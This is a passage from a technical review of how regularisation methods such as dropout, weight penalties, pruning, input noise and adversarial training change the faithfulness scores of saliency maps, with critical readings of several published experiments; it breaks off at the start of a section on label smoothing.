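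Deep networks add another complication because dropout usually switches off their hidden neurons. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) trained small networks on logic gates with dropout rates from 0 to 0.5. Dropout made the hidden neurons more redundant and reduced reliance on any one of them, but it also removed information about irrelevant inputs. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on several small logic tasks at once, and found that dropout reduced the effective number of features they represented by up to 50%, with narrow networks losing the most. The paper proposes that storing each feature in several neurons uses up capacity, so the network drops the less essential features.

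A network trained with dropout may spread each feature over more neurons while using fewer features of the input. Deletion metrics remove parts of the input, so redundancy among neurons doesn't necessarily make the deletion curve fall more slowly.

### The experiment on time series

Löffler and colleagues tested dropout, L1 and L2 separately on a small convolutional network, using three public datasets. FordA and FordB contain engine noise in two classes, and NATOPS contains sensor recordings of people making aircraft-handling signals. In their main experiments, the same type of network had accuracies of 89.4% on FordA, 75.5% on FordB and 95.8% on NATOPS.

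The researchers trained two models per setting, each from a different random seed, and made saliency maps with nine methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop, Grad-CAM, LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation, Guided Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map. Kernel SHAP is related to LIME and divides the credit for a prediction according to a rule from game theory. The researchers perturbed 20% of the input values and pooled the scores of the nine methods.

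They based their hypotheses on the textbook account of how each regulariser changes a network's reliance on its features. Dropout should make a network rely less on individual features. They expected this to improve results on TI, which can remove points anywhere in the recording, and to worsen results on TS, which removes one connected stretch. L1 should leave a small set of important features and so improve results on TS. L2 should make the learned features more equal in importance, so they expected maps to do about equally well on both metrics.

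| Regulariser | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Better TI, worse TS | Small amounts gave better TI than L1 or L2 on all three datasets |
| L1 | Better TS | Better TS on all three datasets |
| L2 | Similar results on TI and TS | Better TS on FordA and FordB |

Accuracy explains little of the difference in faithfulness scores. On FordA, accuracy stayed within 1% for the models compared, yet their faithfulness scores differed strongly. On FordB, accuracy declined as regularisation got stronger. On NATOPS, dropout reliably improved accuracy, while weight penalties helped less consistently at high strengths. With an L1 strength of 0.05, the network did no better than guessing on FordA, so Löffler and colleagues couldn't compute a meaningful faithfulness score.

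Löffler and colleagues found that a dropout rate of 0.2 was an outlier that markedly improved faithfulness scores across datasets, but they don't explain why. Overall, they report that regularisation had a large but inconsistent influence, and that strong regularisation tended to lower TI and raise TS.

### Does spreading reliance explain the result?

The linear example supports part of the reasoning, that TI worsens much less than TS when the model relies on scattered features. When the two copies are far apart, spreading reliance across them lowers the TS score from 0.48 to 0.10 but raises the mean probability used to compute TI only from 0.66 to 0.79.

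In the example, the L1 model has the best TI and the dropout model has the worst, the reverse of what Löffler and colleagues found. Either dropout didn't spread reliance over the inputs, or something other than the spreading of reliance affected the scores.

Lower confidence could explain the result. Suppose dropout also halves the logit, so that each copy contributes 1 instead of 2. The probabilities are then 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.70, which beats the L2 model's 0.72. Dropout would have to lower the logit to about 1.4 to beat the L1 model as well. However, weight penalties also tend to hold down logits, so this explanation works only if dropout reduced confidence more than they did. The published results don't include the models' confidence, so we can't tell whether it did.

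The 20% limit on perturbation is a less promising explanation. If we stop after deleting one of the two inputs, the mean probabilities are 0.74 for L1, 0.84 for L2 and 0.93 for dropout. The gap between L1 and dropout grows from 0.13 to 0.19 because the dropout model can still rely on the remaining input. A small budget should therefore make a model that spreads its reliance across inputs look even worse.

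The linear example may also be a poor guide to this network. A linear model has a separate weight for every input, which L1 can set to zero. A convolutional network slides the same filters along the whole recording, so L1 can simplify the patterns that the filters detect but can't make the network ignore a specific input, for example the fortieth reading. The network also uses batch normalisation, which rescales the output of each filter, so shrinking a whole filter reduces the penalty without changing what the network computes.

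Just before the softmax, the network keeps only the highest value of each feature map across the whole recording. With the filter sizes that Löffler and colleagues used, that value comes from a window of 15 readings. If we delete the best-matching window, the next-best match supplies the value. A network that relies on a simple pattern repeated throughout the engine noise could therefore withstand many deletions, unlike one that relies on a rarer, more detailed pattern. If weight penalties made the network rely on simple patterns, they would worsen TI without making the maps less faithful. This is only a conjecture, but it fits Löffler and colleagues' suggestion that weight penalties leave fewer and less predictive features. Deleting windows at random would be one way to test it.

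Chance is hard to rule out too. Two seeds are too few to estimate how much the scores vary between runs, and the FordB accuracy of 75.5% had a spread of 1.7 points in the main experiments. The jump at a dropout rate of 0.2 looks like noise, since nothing in the theory singles out that value, but it appeared on more than one dataset, which makes an unlucky seed a less convincing explanation. The jump also doesn't fit the hypothesis that more dropout steadily helps TI.

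Scoring random maps for every regularised network would have settled much of this. If their scores had improved under dropout as much as those of the real maps, the improvement would have come from how the network responds to deletion. Löffler and colleagues scored random maps only for a different architecture, where they had a TI of 0.57. The experiment is good evidence that regularisation changes TI and TS, but weak evidence that dropout makes maps more faithful.

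### Later tests of dropout and weight decay

In a later experiment on a different kind of network, neither weight decay nor dropout fundamentally changed faithfulness. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) trained graph attention networks on Cora, a collection of scientific papers linked by citations. These networks learn an attention weight for each link, and the study used those weights to compute attributions. It varied weight decay from 0 to 0.01 and dropout from 0 to 0.8, and averaged faithfulness over seven measures.

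This doesn't directly contradict Löffler and colleagues, because the measures differ. Six of the seven are correlations between the attributions and the changes in output when a link is removed. Shrinking all the effects of removal by the same factor changes TI and TS but not a correlation. If regularisation mainly changed the model's confidence or its general resistance to deletion, we'd expect TI and TS to change while the correlations barely changed. Averaging seven measures could also hide opposite changes among them. The protein experiments by Adebayo and colleagues likewise found no benefit from dropout or weight decay.

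Weight decay can sometimes still have a large effect on which features a model relies on. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) studied models trained with masks that mark irrelevant parts of an input so that training can discourage their use. On DecoyDERM, a dataset of skin images with planted false clues, the amount of weight decay was one of the most critical settings for avoiding those clues, alongside the strength of the guidance. But without masks, accuracy collapsed for one of the techniques regardless of the amount of weight decay. Weight decay does not distinguish false clues from real ones, so it could help only when the masks identified the false ones.

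In the duplicate-feature example, suppose $x_1$ were a watermark and $x_2$ a faint view of the horse. L1 would put the weight on the watermark because it is the stronger signal. The model would have a simple map and an excellent deletion score, but it would fail on pictures without a watermark.

### Sparsity without smaller logits

An L1 penalty both makes weights sparse and shrinks them, so it changes reliance and confidence together. Henderson, Clevert and Montanari (2021), in *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity*, used a penalty that separates these effects. They avoided L1 and L2 because penalising weight size damaged their models' numerical predictions of chemical properties.

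They borrowed the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For the $n$ weights that lead to one output, taken as absolute values with mean $\bar w$, it is

$$G = \sum_{j}\sum_{k}\frac{|w_j - w_k|}{2(n^2-n)\,\bar w}.$$

The Gini coefficient $G$ is 0 if all the weights are equal and 1 if only one of them isn't zero. In the duplicate-feature example, the L1 model's weights (4, 0) have a coefficient of 1, while the L2 model's (3.2, 1.6) and the dropout model's (2, 4) both have 0.33. Doubling all the weights leaves the coefficient unchanged. Henderson and colleagues average $G$ over the network's outputs and divide the training loss by the fifth power of that average, so an average of 0.5 multiplies the loss by 32. Training therefore pushes each output to depend on a few of the network's internal features.

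Tests of the penalty used artificial chemistry tasks in which the relevant atoms are known. One task asks whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, so a good map should mark the atoms of the ring. Each combination had 80 trials, and the maps were scored from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the map can't distinguish relevant atoms from others. For one type of network, the penalty raised the score of Grad-CAM on the last layer from 0.678 to 0.718. The score for class activation maps, which multiply the internal features by the output weights, was already 0.989 and rose to 0.990. On a harder task with three chemical groups, the score rose from 0.621 to 0.653.

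The penalty didn't help every map. On the harder task, the score for a method that uses only the largest output weight fell from 0.556 to 0.510. These averages come from eighty trials, which makes them far more dependable than results from two seeds, but comparing a map with the atoms that define the correct answer measures localisation rather than faithfulness. A higher score means either that the map reflects the model more faithfully or that the model relies more on the right atoms.

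### Pruning

Pruning removes weights from a network, usually the smallest ones. It normally serves to reduce the computation needed to run the network, but it can also act as a regulariser by removing redundant connections. In the last two years, researchers have tested the effect of pruning on saliency maps far more often than the effect of dropout or weight decay.

Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, pruned a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes. After each round of pruning, they reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained again. Accuracy barely changed, from 84.2% before pruning to 85.6% with 30% of the weights removed and 84.0% with 70% removed. They then tested the saliency maps with ROAD, which removes pixels and fills the gaps from neighbouring pixels. Plain gradient maps improved most at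 about 20% pruning, while integrated gradients changed little at that level and improved most at 50% to 70%.

They had expected pruning to make the model rely on a smaller set of essential features. If that fully explained the improvement, both kinds of map should probably have improved at the same level of pruning, since they explained the same models. The difference suggests that pruning also changed how well each map tracked the model. But without a random pixel ranking as a baseline for each model, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the models becoming more sensitive to missing pixels.

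The same problem affects *Smaller is Better* (2025), in which Suwal, Garg and colleagues pruned 10% to 20% of a traffic-sign classifier. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels from images of American signs, accuracy fell faster for most of the pruned models than for the unpruned one, which they took as evidence of more faithful maps. But the pruned models were also less accurate on these signs to begin with, at 91.3% to 95.4% compared with 97.6%, so their curves started lower. On German signs, the curves of the pruned and unpruned models overlapped.

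They describe the pruned models' maps as sparser, though the measured concentration of the scores hardly changed. When they removed pixels from the American signs, the unpruned ResNet's accuracy stayed nearly flat, and they concluded that its maps were unfaithful. But the model could equally be coping well with missing pixels, in which case every map would produce a flat curve.

#### Random maps on pruned models

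Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, included the missing comparison. Zhang pruned a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and then trained it further to recover accuracy. Because further training changes a model by itself, the study also has a control that received the same training without any pruning. Zhang computed deletion areas on 2,000 pictures, both for a map designed for transformers and for a random order of pixels:

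| Model | Confidence | Deletion area, map | Deletion area, random order | Lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.78 | 0.216 | 0.394 | 0.18 |
| Further training only | 0.89 | 0.210 | 0.385 | 0.18 |
| 50% pruned | 0.89 | 0.205 | 0.389 | 0.18 |
| 70% pruned | 0.86 | 0.180 | 0.317 | 0.14 |
| 90% pruned | 0.59 | 0.084 | 0.093 | 0.01 |

The maps' scores in the third column improve steadily with pruning, with a large gain at 90%, but the scores for the random order improve even faster. The heavily pruned model loses confidence whichever pixels we delete, so it is more fragile, and its maps no longer beat the random order on this metric. Another test also suggests that pruning makes the model more fragile. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of the network's internal activations with their averages, the original model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% pruned model kept 50% and the 90%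 pruned model kept 2%.

Adjusting for the starting confidence wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the 70% pruned model would still have looked better than the original. Dividing the area under each deletion curve by the model's confidence on the intact image gives 0.265 for the original model and 0.197 for the pruned one.

The maps of the 90% pruned model still identify useful pixels, despite their lead of only 0.01 on deletion. On insertion, they reached an area of 0.354, compared with 0.093 for a random order. That lead of 0.26 is larger than the original model's 0.20, though smaller than the 0.32 of the control with further training. The deletion metric can no longer detect that the maps are useful, because no ranking can do much better than another when almost any deletion destroys the prediction.

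#### When a pruned model stops responding

At the other extreme, a model can become so insensitive that every map fails. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) pruned up to 95% of the weights from two kinds of convolutional network for chest X-rays and skin images, using three random seeds. They scored Grad-CAM maps by the average drop in confidence as a share of the starting confidence.

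One study compared four ways of choosing which weights to remove. Two of them, SNIP and GraSP, use gradients to find the connections that matter for training. With these two methods, the faithfulness scores stayed fairly stable while predictive performance declined. Removing the smallest weights did not lower the scores much at first, but they collapsed at high levels of pruning. Random pruning brought the scores close to zero almost immediately.

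Khalid and colleagues conclude that gradient-based pruning preserves explanations better. They trained the networks after SNIP and GraSP pruning but not after the other two methods, so the comparison isn't quite fair to those two, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Training might have repaired much of the damage from removing the smallest weights.

Their analysis of the collapse measured how many of the gradients that Grad-CAM relies on were almost zero. In a ResNet-50 for chest X-rays, the share was 29% before pruning. After 95% of the weights were removed, it was 30% with SNIP but 100% with magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights. The magnitude-pruned network's feature maps were still active, so it was still processing the image, but small changes in those features had almost no effect on the class score.

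A faithfulness score near zero may mean that the highlighted regions no longer match the model's decision process. It may also mean that the network gives nearly the same output for any input, in which case no map can produce a large drop in confidence.

#### Removing layers from language models

In language models, these scores can vary erratically even when accuracy holds steady. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on eight datasets and measured comprehensiveness, the drop in confidence when the highest-ranked words are removed. They ranked the words with LIME and Kernel SHAP, averaging over three seeds.

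Accuracy usually changed little for the first eight layers, while faithfulness often changed a lot. These are the LIME results for Llama-3 8B on BoolQ:

| Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.1% | 0.384 |
| 1 | 82.0% | 0.088 |
| 4 | 82.2% | 0.342 |
| 8 | 82.3% | 0.336 |
| 12 | 80.0% | 0.333 |

Removing one layer cut the score by more than three quarters, and removing three more layers restored most of it. A gradual loss of redundant features can't easily explain this. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that falling confidence may partly cause lower scores, and that removing a layer can affect both useful and noisy signals. They found that scores fluctuated most on datasets with answers one or two tokens long, where a small disturbance changes the probability a lot.

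Pruning can also raise the score while making the model much worse. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, removing 16 layers reduced Llama-3's accuracy from 77.6% to 49.1%, about the level of guessing, while its comprehensiveness rose from 0.105 to 0.238. Llama-2's accuracy was already near that level before pruning, and it was 49.1% with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 layers removed. Its comprehensiveness at these settings was 0.200, 0.233, 0.123, −0.012 and 0.246, respectively.

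## Input noise and adversarial training

Adding noise to the training inputs, or training on adversarial examples, can make a gradient map much more faithful to what the network does. The evidence that regularisation improves the map itself, rather than just its score on a faithfulness metric, is stronger for these methods than for dropout or weight penalties.

### Why an accurate network can have a misleading gradient

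A gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change in a feature, while a deletion test removes the feature entirely. A Taylor expansion relates the two. Setting feature $j$ to zero lowers the output $f$ by

$$f(x) - f(x_{j\to 0}) = x_j\,g_j - \tfrac12\,x_j^2\,h_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the feature's value, $g_j$ is the gradient at the actual input, and $h_j$ is the second derivative, or curvature, at some point between $x_j$ and zero. If the output is a straight-line function of the feature, $h_j$ is zero and the gradient times the value gives the exact effect. Otherwise the error grows with the square of the change. For a change one hundredth as large, the first term shrinks by a factor of 100 and the second by 10,000, so a gradient can be accurate for tiny changes and useless for deletion.

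The model $f = 3x_1 + x_2 + 0.05\sin(100x_2)$ includes a small but steep ripple, its last term, like the one Srinivas and Fleuret added to a loss. The ripple never moves the output by more than 0.05, so it hardly ever changes a prediction. When both features equal 1, the gradient is 3 for the first feature and 5.3 for the second, but setting each feature to zero separately lowers the output by 3 and 0.97. The gradient map therefore ranks the features in the wrong order, and measuring test accuracy would not reveal this.

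Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. These networks are made of many linear pieces with no curvature inside them, but the gradient jumps between pieces, and these jumps cause the same problem. In *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, a review of models that predict gene regulation from DNA, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) attribute unstable gradient maps in models that do well on held-out data to such local roughness. They trace the roughness to noise in the data and to overfitting that doesn't hurt test performance.

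### How noise and attacks change the function

Suppose training adds Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each input and measures the squared error. If the network fits an example exactly and is quadratic nearby, its average error on the noisy copies is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\eta)-y)^2\big] = \sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2 + \sigma^4\Big(\tfrac12\lVert H\rVert^2 + \tfrac14(\operatorname{tr}H)^2\Big).$$

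Here $g$ is the gradient, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, $\lVert H\rVert^2$ is the sum of its squared entries and $\operatorname{tr}H$ is the sum of its diagonal. The error on this example is zero without noise, however steep or curved the function is, but with noise it increases with both steepness and curvature.

The penalty on steepness also helps to straighten the function. If the output has to rise by 3 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, a constant slope of 3 has a mean square of 9, while a slope of 6 over half the range and 0 over the rest has a mean square of 18. But noise only covers the neighbourhood of each training example, so the function may still bend along the way if deletion moves the input much further than the noise did.

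Adversarial training adds a different penalty. If an attacker may move each feature by at most a small amount $\epsilon$, the worst case is roughly

$$\max_{|\delta_j|\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\approx\ell(x)+\epsilon\sum_j\left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_j}\right|,$$

because the attacker moves every feature in the direction that raises the loss $\ell$. Training on such attacks penalises the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which favours sparse gradients. Attacks limited in some other way penalise a different measure of the gradient's size. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) uses this duality to design attacks that give gradient maps a chosen structure, such as sparsity or connectedness.

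In a linear model the gradient equals the weights, so noise acts much like an L2 penalty and these attacks much like an L1 penalty. Both methods can therefore change which features a model relies on as well as the accuracy of its gradient map. Nourelahi and colleagues found that adversarial training also lowers a model's confidence, so a better deletion score for a robust model is weak evidence that its maps are more faithful.

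Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, compare gradients with decision boundaries, the borders in input space where the predicted class changes. The direction perpendicular to the nearest boundary gives the combination of features that would change the prediction with the smallest move. In a ReLU network, which is piecewise linear, the gradient describes only the piece containing the input, and the nearest boundary may lie on another. Wang et al. prove that if the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance and the boundary is a distance $d$ away, the gradient differs from the perpendicular direction by at most $\lambda d$.

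On ImageNet, the measured difference was 8.48 for an ordinary network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three adversarially trained ones. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 59.9 to 1.23. Part of this may be a matter of scale, because adversarial training shrinks gradients and the distances are not relative to their length. (Two vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart.)

A network's smoothness can also directly affect a faithfulness metric. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) replaced the ReLU units of an image network with softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU. This significantly reduced infidelity, the squared difference between the change in the network's output predicted from the map and the actual change. Replacing max pooling with a smooth approximation had a similar effect.

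Some of that gain may come from smaller outputs, because infidelity is sensitive to output size. Randomising only the network's last layer improved the infidelity of integrated gradients from 2.84 to 0.06, averaged over ten pictures, although the network could no longer classify anything.

### Proteins with a planted signal

To test a map without relying on deletion, researchers can build a dataset in which they decide what determines the label. Adebayo and colleagues did this with artificial protein sequences of 40 amino acids each. In their helix task, a sequence belongs to the "high" class if it contains the signal, an unbroken run of at least six amino acids from a list of six. Every sequence also contains a distractor, a stretch of six positions that mixes amino acids from the list with others. Random amino acids not on the list fill the remaining positions. The turn and sheet tasks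 work the same way with different lists.

They scored each map by precision at $k$, the fraction of its $k$ highest-ranked positions that belong to the signal, where $k$ is the number of signal positions. If the signal has six positions and five of them are in the map's top six, the map scores 0.83. A random ranking would average 6/40, or 0.15, and a map that marked the signal and the distractor equally would score about 0.5.

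This is a test of faithfulness only if the network really uses the signal and ignores the distractor. Adebayo and colleagues required test accuracy close to 100%, and the same performance after removing the distractor. They also report that changing the distractor left the logits unchanged. This last result is needed to rule out a network that passes the first two checks by counting the listed amino acids anywhere in the sequence instead of detecting a run. With three in the distractor, a high sequence has nine and a low one has three; without the distractor, they have six and zero. A threshold of 4.5 classifies all four cases correctly, but the distractor still affects the logit, so a map that marked it would be faithful.

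They tried three strengths of each regulariser and kept the strongest one that still gave perfect test accuracy. For each setting they trained five models and scored the maps of 50 test sequences. These are the results for a convolutional network:

| Training | Gradient, helix | Gradient, turn | Gradient, sheet | SmoothGrad, helix | Integrated gradients, helix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
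| Dropout | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Weight decay | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Noise, low | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Noise, medium | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Without regularisation, the gradient maps scored roughly what we'd expect if they didn't distinguish the signal from the distractor. Dropout and weight decay made little difference, input noise raised precision to about 0.8, and adversarial training made it nearly perfect. A difference in confidence can't explain this, since precision at $k$ doesn't use probabilities or damaged inputs.

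Integrated gradients stayed between 0.85 and 0.89 on the helix task under every kind of training. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that this is because the method compares the input with a baseline. For someone who already has an unregularised model, switching to integrated gradients would have helped about as much as retraining with noise.

The paper's results are inconsistent. In the text, the gradient and SmoothGrad maps of unregularised models have precisions of 0.12 and 0.09, below the 0.15 of a random ranking, but in the table their precisions range from 0.41 to 0.47 across the three tasks. According to the summary, dropout and weight decay had no meaningful benefit, but on the helix task SmoothGrad's precision rose from 0.44 to about 0.85 with either of them. Its precision didn't rise like this on the other two tasks, so the increase may be specific to the helix task or a mistake in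 the table.

The table also lists identical scores for the two noise strengths in eleven of twelve cases, and for two strengths of adversarial training in all twelve. This is very unlikely for separately trained models, so the table is not a reliable guide to the effect of strength. The main contrast is better supported, because it appears in all three tasks and would be larger if the table used the lower figures from the text.

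Adebayo and colleagues also trained models on 36,000 variants of an antibody to predict binding. To line the sequences up, they inserted gap symbols, which don't encode the label. Gradient maps of the unregularised model gave the gaps significant weight, while those of the noise-trained and adversarially trained models gave them little. They showed this with example heatmaps and didn't report a score.

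The researchers recommend replacing adversarial training with input noise, which they say doesn't reduce accuracy. The planted tasks can't test whether noise preserves accuracy, because the researchers discarded any strength of noise or adversarial training that reduced it. Noise also doesn't quite match adversarial training in the table, at 0.81 against 0.99.

### Gradients that mark where the signal could have been

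These failures depended on the distractor, since even the unregularised network's gradients marked the right amino acids on sequences without one. Shah and colleagues saw a similar failure in 2021, when ordinary gradients marked the meaningless pattern in their pictures as well as the digit.

Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy on these pictures, but the gradients of the adversarially trained ones marked only the digit. When the researchers put the digit in the top half of every picture, the gradients of ordinary networks also marked only the digit. They concluded that an ordinary network's gradient also marks places where the digit appears in other pictures, and called this feature leakage.

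A simplified dataset shows how a gradient can disagree with the effect of setting a number to zero. Each input is a list of ten numbers. Nine are zero, and the other, which is always among the first five, is +1 or −1. Its sign is the label, so the sum of the first five numbers classifies every input correctly. The gradient of that sum is 1 at all five positions, but four of them already hold zero, so setting those to zero changes nothing.

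The sum is a linear function, so curvature has no effect here. The gradient is misleading because it leaves out the factor $x_j$ in the Taylor expansion. It shows how the output would respond if a signal appeared at a position, whether or not one is there. Shah and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer has a maximum-margin solution with the same flaw, and a trained network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

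Adversarial training removed the leakage. The attacks could change each number by up to 0.35, enough to push the sum of five numbers from 1 to −0.75 and flip the label. A robust network therefore has to ignore small values, for example by counting only the part of each number beyond 0.35. Its gradient is then zero at the four empty positions. That function has a kink, unlike the plain sum, so adversarial training can correct a gradient map while making the function less linear. Reduced curvature explains only part of the benefits of adversarial training.

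Multiplying the gradient by the input would also fix the map in this example, which is consistent with the good results of integrated gradients on the protein tasks. It wouldn't be enough for the digit pictures, because the meaningless pattern also has bright pixels.

Adversarially trained networks passed DiffROAR, Shah and colleagues' retraining test, on ordinary photographs, and stronger attacks during training widened the gap between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked pixels. Small fully connected networks passed on pictures of house numbers even with ordinary training, though adversarially trained versions did 10 to 30 points better with 10% of the pixels kept. On pictures of clothing, the ordinary networks' gradients were no better than a random ranking.

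### The accuracy cost and a smoothing layer

Adversarial training substantially reduces accuracy. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) gives figures comparing ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added smoothing block. The block blurs the network's internal feature maps with a Gaussian filter, recombines them with learned weights and adds the result to the originals.

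Their argument for smoothing starts from a model with a single layer, $f(x) = A(w\cdot x)$, where $A$ is the activation function. Between two nearby inputs $x$ and $x'$, its gradient changes by at most

$$\lVert\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\rVert \le \max|A''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\;\lVert x'-x\rVert.$$

Less curvature therefore means a more stable map. But a map that never changed would be perfectly stable and explain nothing, so faithfulness needs its own test. Bhusal and colleagues used the pixel-removal test ROAD on 1,000 pictures per dataset that all three networks classified correctly. Higher ROAD scores are better:

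| Dataset and measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
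| ImageNette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette, gradient | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| ImageNette, integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 10 to 25 points, and smoothing lowered it by another four on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The faithfulness scores changed by at most 0.07, and on Fashion-MNIST they fell slightly. Without a random ranking for each network to compare against, we can't tell how much of these small changes came from the maps. Using integrated gradients instead of plain gradients on the ordinary networks raised the score by 0.10 to 0.22 without reducing accuracy.

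Adversarial training made the maps sparser, and they changed less when the researchers added noise to the pictures. A second stability measure, which divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, got worse. For gradient maps on Fashion-MNIST, it rose from 11.0 to 13.1, where lower is better, and smoothing lowered it to 11.8. This rise may not mean that the maps became less stable, because a robust network's logits change less, which by itself increases the ratio.

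Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from one to five. Maps from ordinary networks averaged 2.08 for giving enough information to understand the decision, compared with 2.99 for adversarially trained networks and 3.33 for smoothed ones. Ratings of trust in the classification followed the same order, so the students trusted the ordinary networks least, even though those were the most accurate. These ratings measure plausibility, and their improvement was far clearer than any improvement in faithfulness.

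### Harder planted tasks in genomics

The protein experiments use simple tasks, so success on them may not carry over to real models. One short planted run of letters determines the label, and every network reaches perfect accuracy. Real models combine many features, some of which matter only together. Studies of DNA models have used harder planted signals, with less consistent results.

*Robust Neural Networks are More Interpretable for Genomics* (Koo, Qian and colleagues, 2019) found that deeper networks generalised better on artificial DNA but had less interpretable saliency maps. Regularisation, input noise and adversarial training all improved the maps significantly, especially with small datasets. *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods* (Labelson, Tripathy and Koo, 2021) also found that good generalisation didn't imply good maps, but saw no clear trade-off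 between generalisation and map quality. Properly tuned conventional regularisers did well on both.

The most detailed results come from *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* (2022), in which Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues trained 390 networks on sequences of 200 DNA letters. Positive sequences contained at least three copies of certain short patterns, called motifs, in any combination. Negative sequences contained a different set of motifs. The researchers kept the 327 networks with an AUROC above 0.97, meaning that each ranked a random positive sequence above a random negative one more than 97% of the time.

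For each map, they divided the average score at the planted motifs by the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere. Among the networks they kept, this signal-to-noise ratio was unrelated to test performance. It varied a great deal with the training method and the design of the network:

| First-layer activation | Batch normalisation | Standard | Input noise | Adversarial | Spectral penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
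| ReLU | No | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 1.57 |
| ReLU | Yes | 1.48 | 0.88 | – | 1.36 |
| Exponential | No | 1.72 | 2.49 | 1.15 | 1.78 |
| Exponential | Yes | 2.45 | 2.98 | – | 2.04 |

The spectral penalty limits how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. Input noise beat standard training in three of the four designs, and the exception had only four standard networks. Adversarial training did worse than standard training in both designs that had results, which contradicts the protein study and Koo and colleagues. Average AUROC for these groups ranged only from 0.973 to 0.977.

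The disagreement may come from the measure. Precision at $k$ ignores the size of the scores, whereas the signal-to-noise ratio can drop sharply because of ten bad positions. The standard networks also used dropout, so they weren't an unregularised baseline. Because the networks weren't perfect, some may have relied on only a few of the motifs, and a faithful map of such a network would get a low signal-to-noise ratio.

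The activation function mattered as much as the regulariser. In standard networks without batch normalisation, using an exponential activation in the first layer raised the ratio from 0.78 to 1.72. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that less curvature always gives better maps, since an exponential curves more than a ReLU. Nagai and colleagues explain that strongly nonlinear activations amplify the motifs and suppress the background.

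DNA models have a further source of error, unrelated to roughness. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, traced it to the way networks receive DNA, as four numbers per position, one of them 1 and the others 0. These numbers, $a$, $c$, $g$ and $t$, always add up to 1, so a network can include a term such as $5(a+c+g+t-1)$, which is zero for every real sequence but adds 5 to all four gradients at that position. Subtracting the average of the four gradients from each one removes this shared offset without retraining. Noisy inputs no longer add up to 1, so training with noise would also penalise such a term, which may be one reason noise training helps.

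*Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* (December 2025) used planted signals that were closer to real biology, adding artificial genetic variants to real UK Biobank data on human height. Every method found all the variants with additive effects, where each copy adds the same amount. At strict thresholds, gradient methods without smoothing found few of the recessive variants, and smoothed versions found many more. A recessive variant has no effect until a person carries two copies, so its effect is nonlinear in the number of copies, the case where the Taylor expansion predicts problems for gradient methods. However, the smoothing was applied to the maps and not during training, so the experiment doesn't show whether training with noise would have found the same variants.

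## Label smoothing, distillation and mixed training images

Noise training changes only the inputs. Label smoothing and distillation soften the labels without changing the inputs, while Mixup and CutMix change both. These four methods usually raise accuracy slightly, but they can change faithfulness scores much more.

### What softer targets ask for

With $K$ classes, label smoothing replaces each target $y_k$, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, with

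$$y_k^{\mathrm{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

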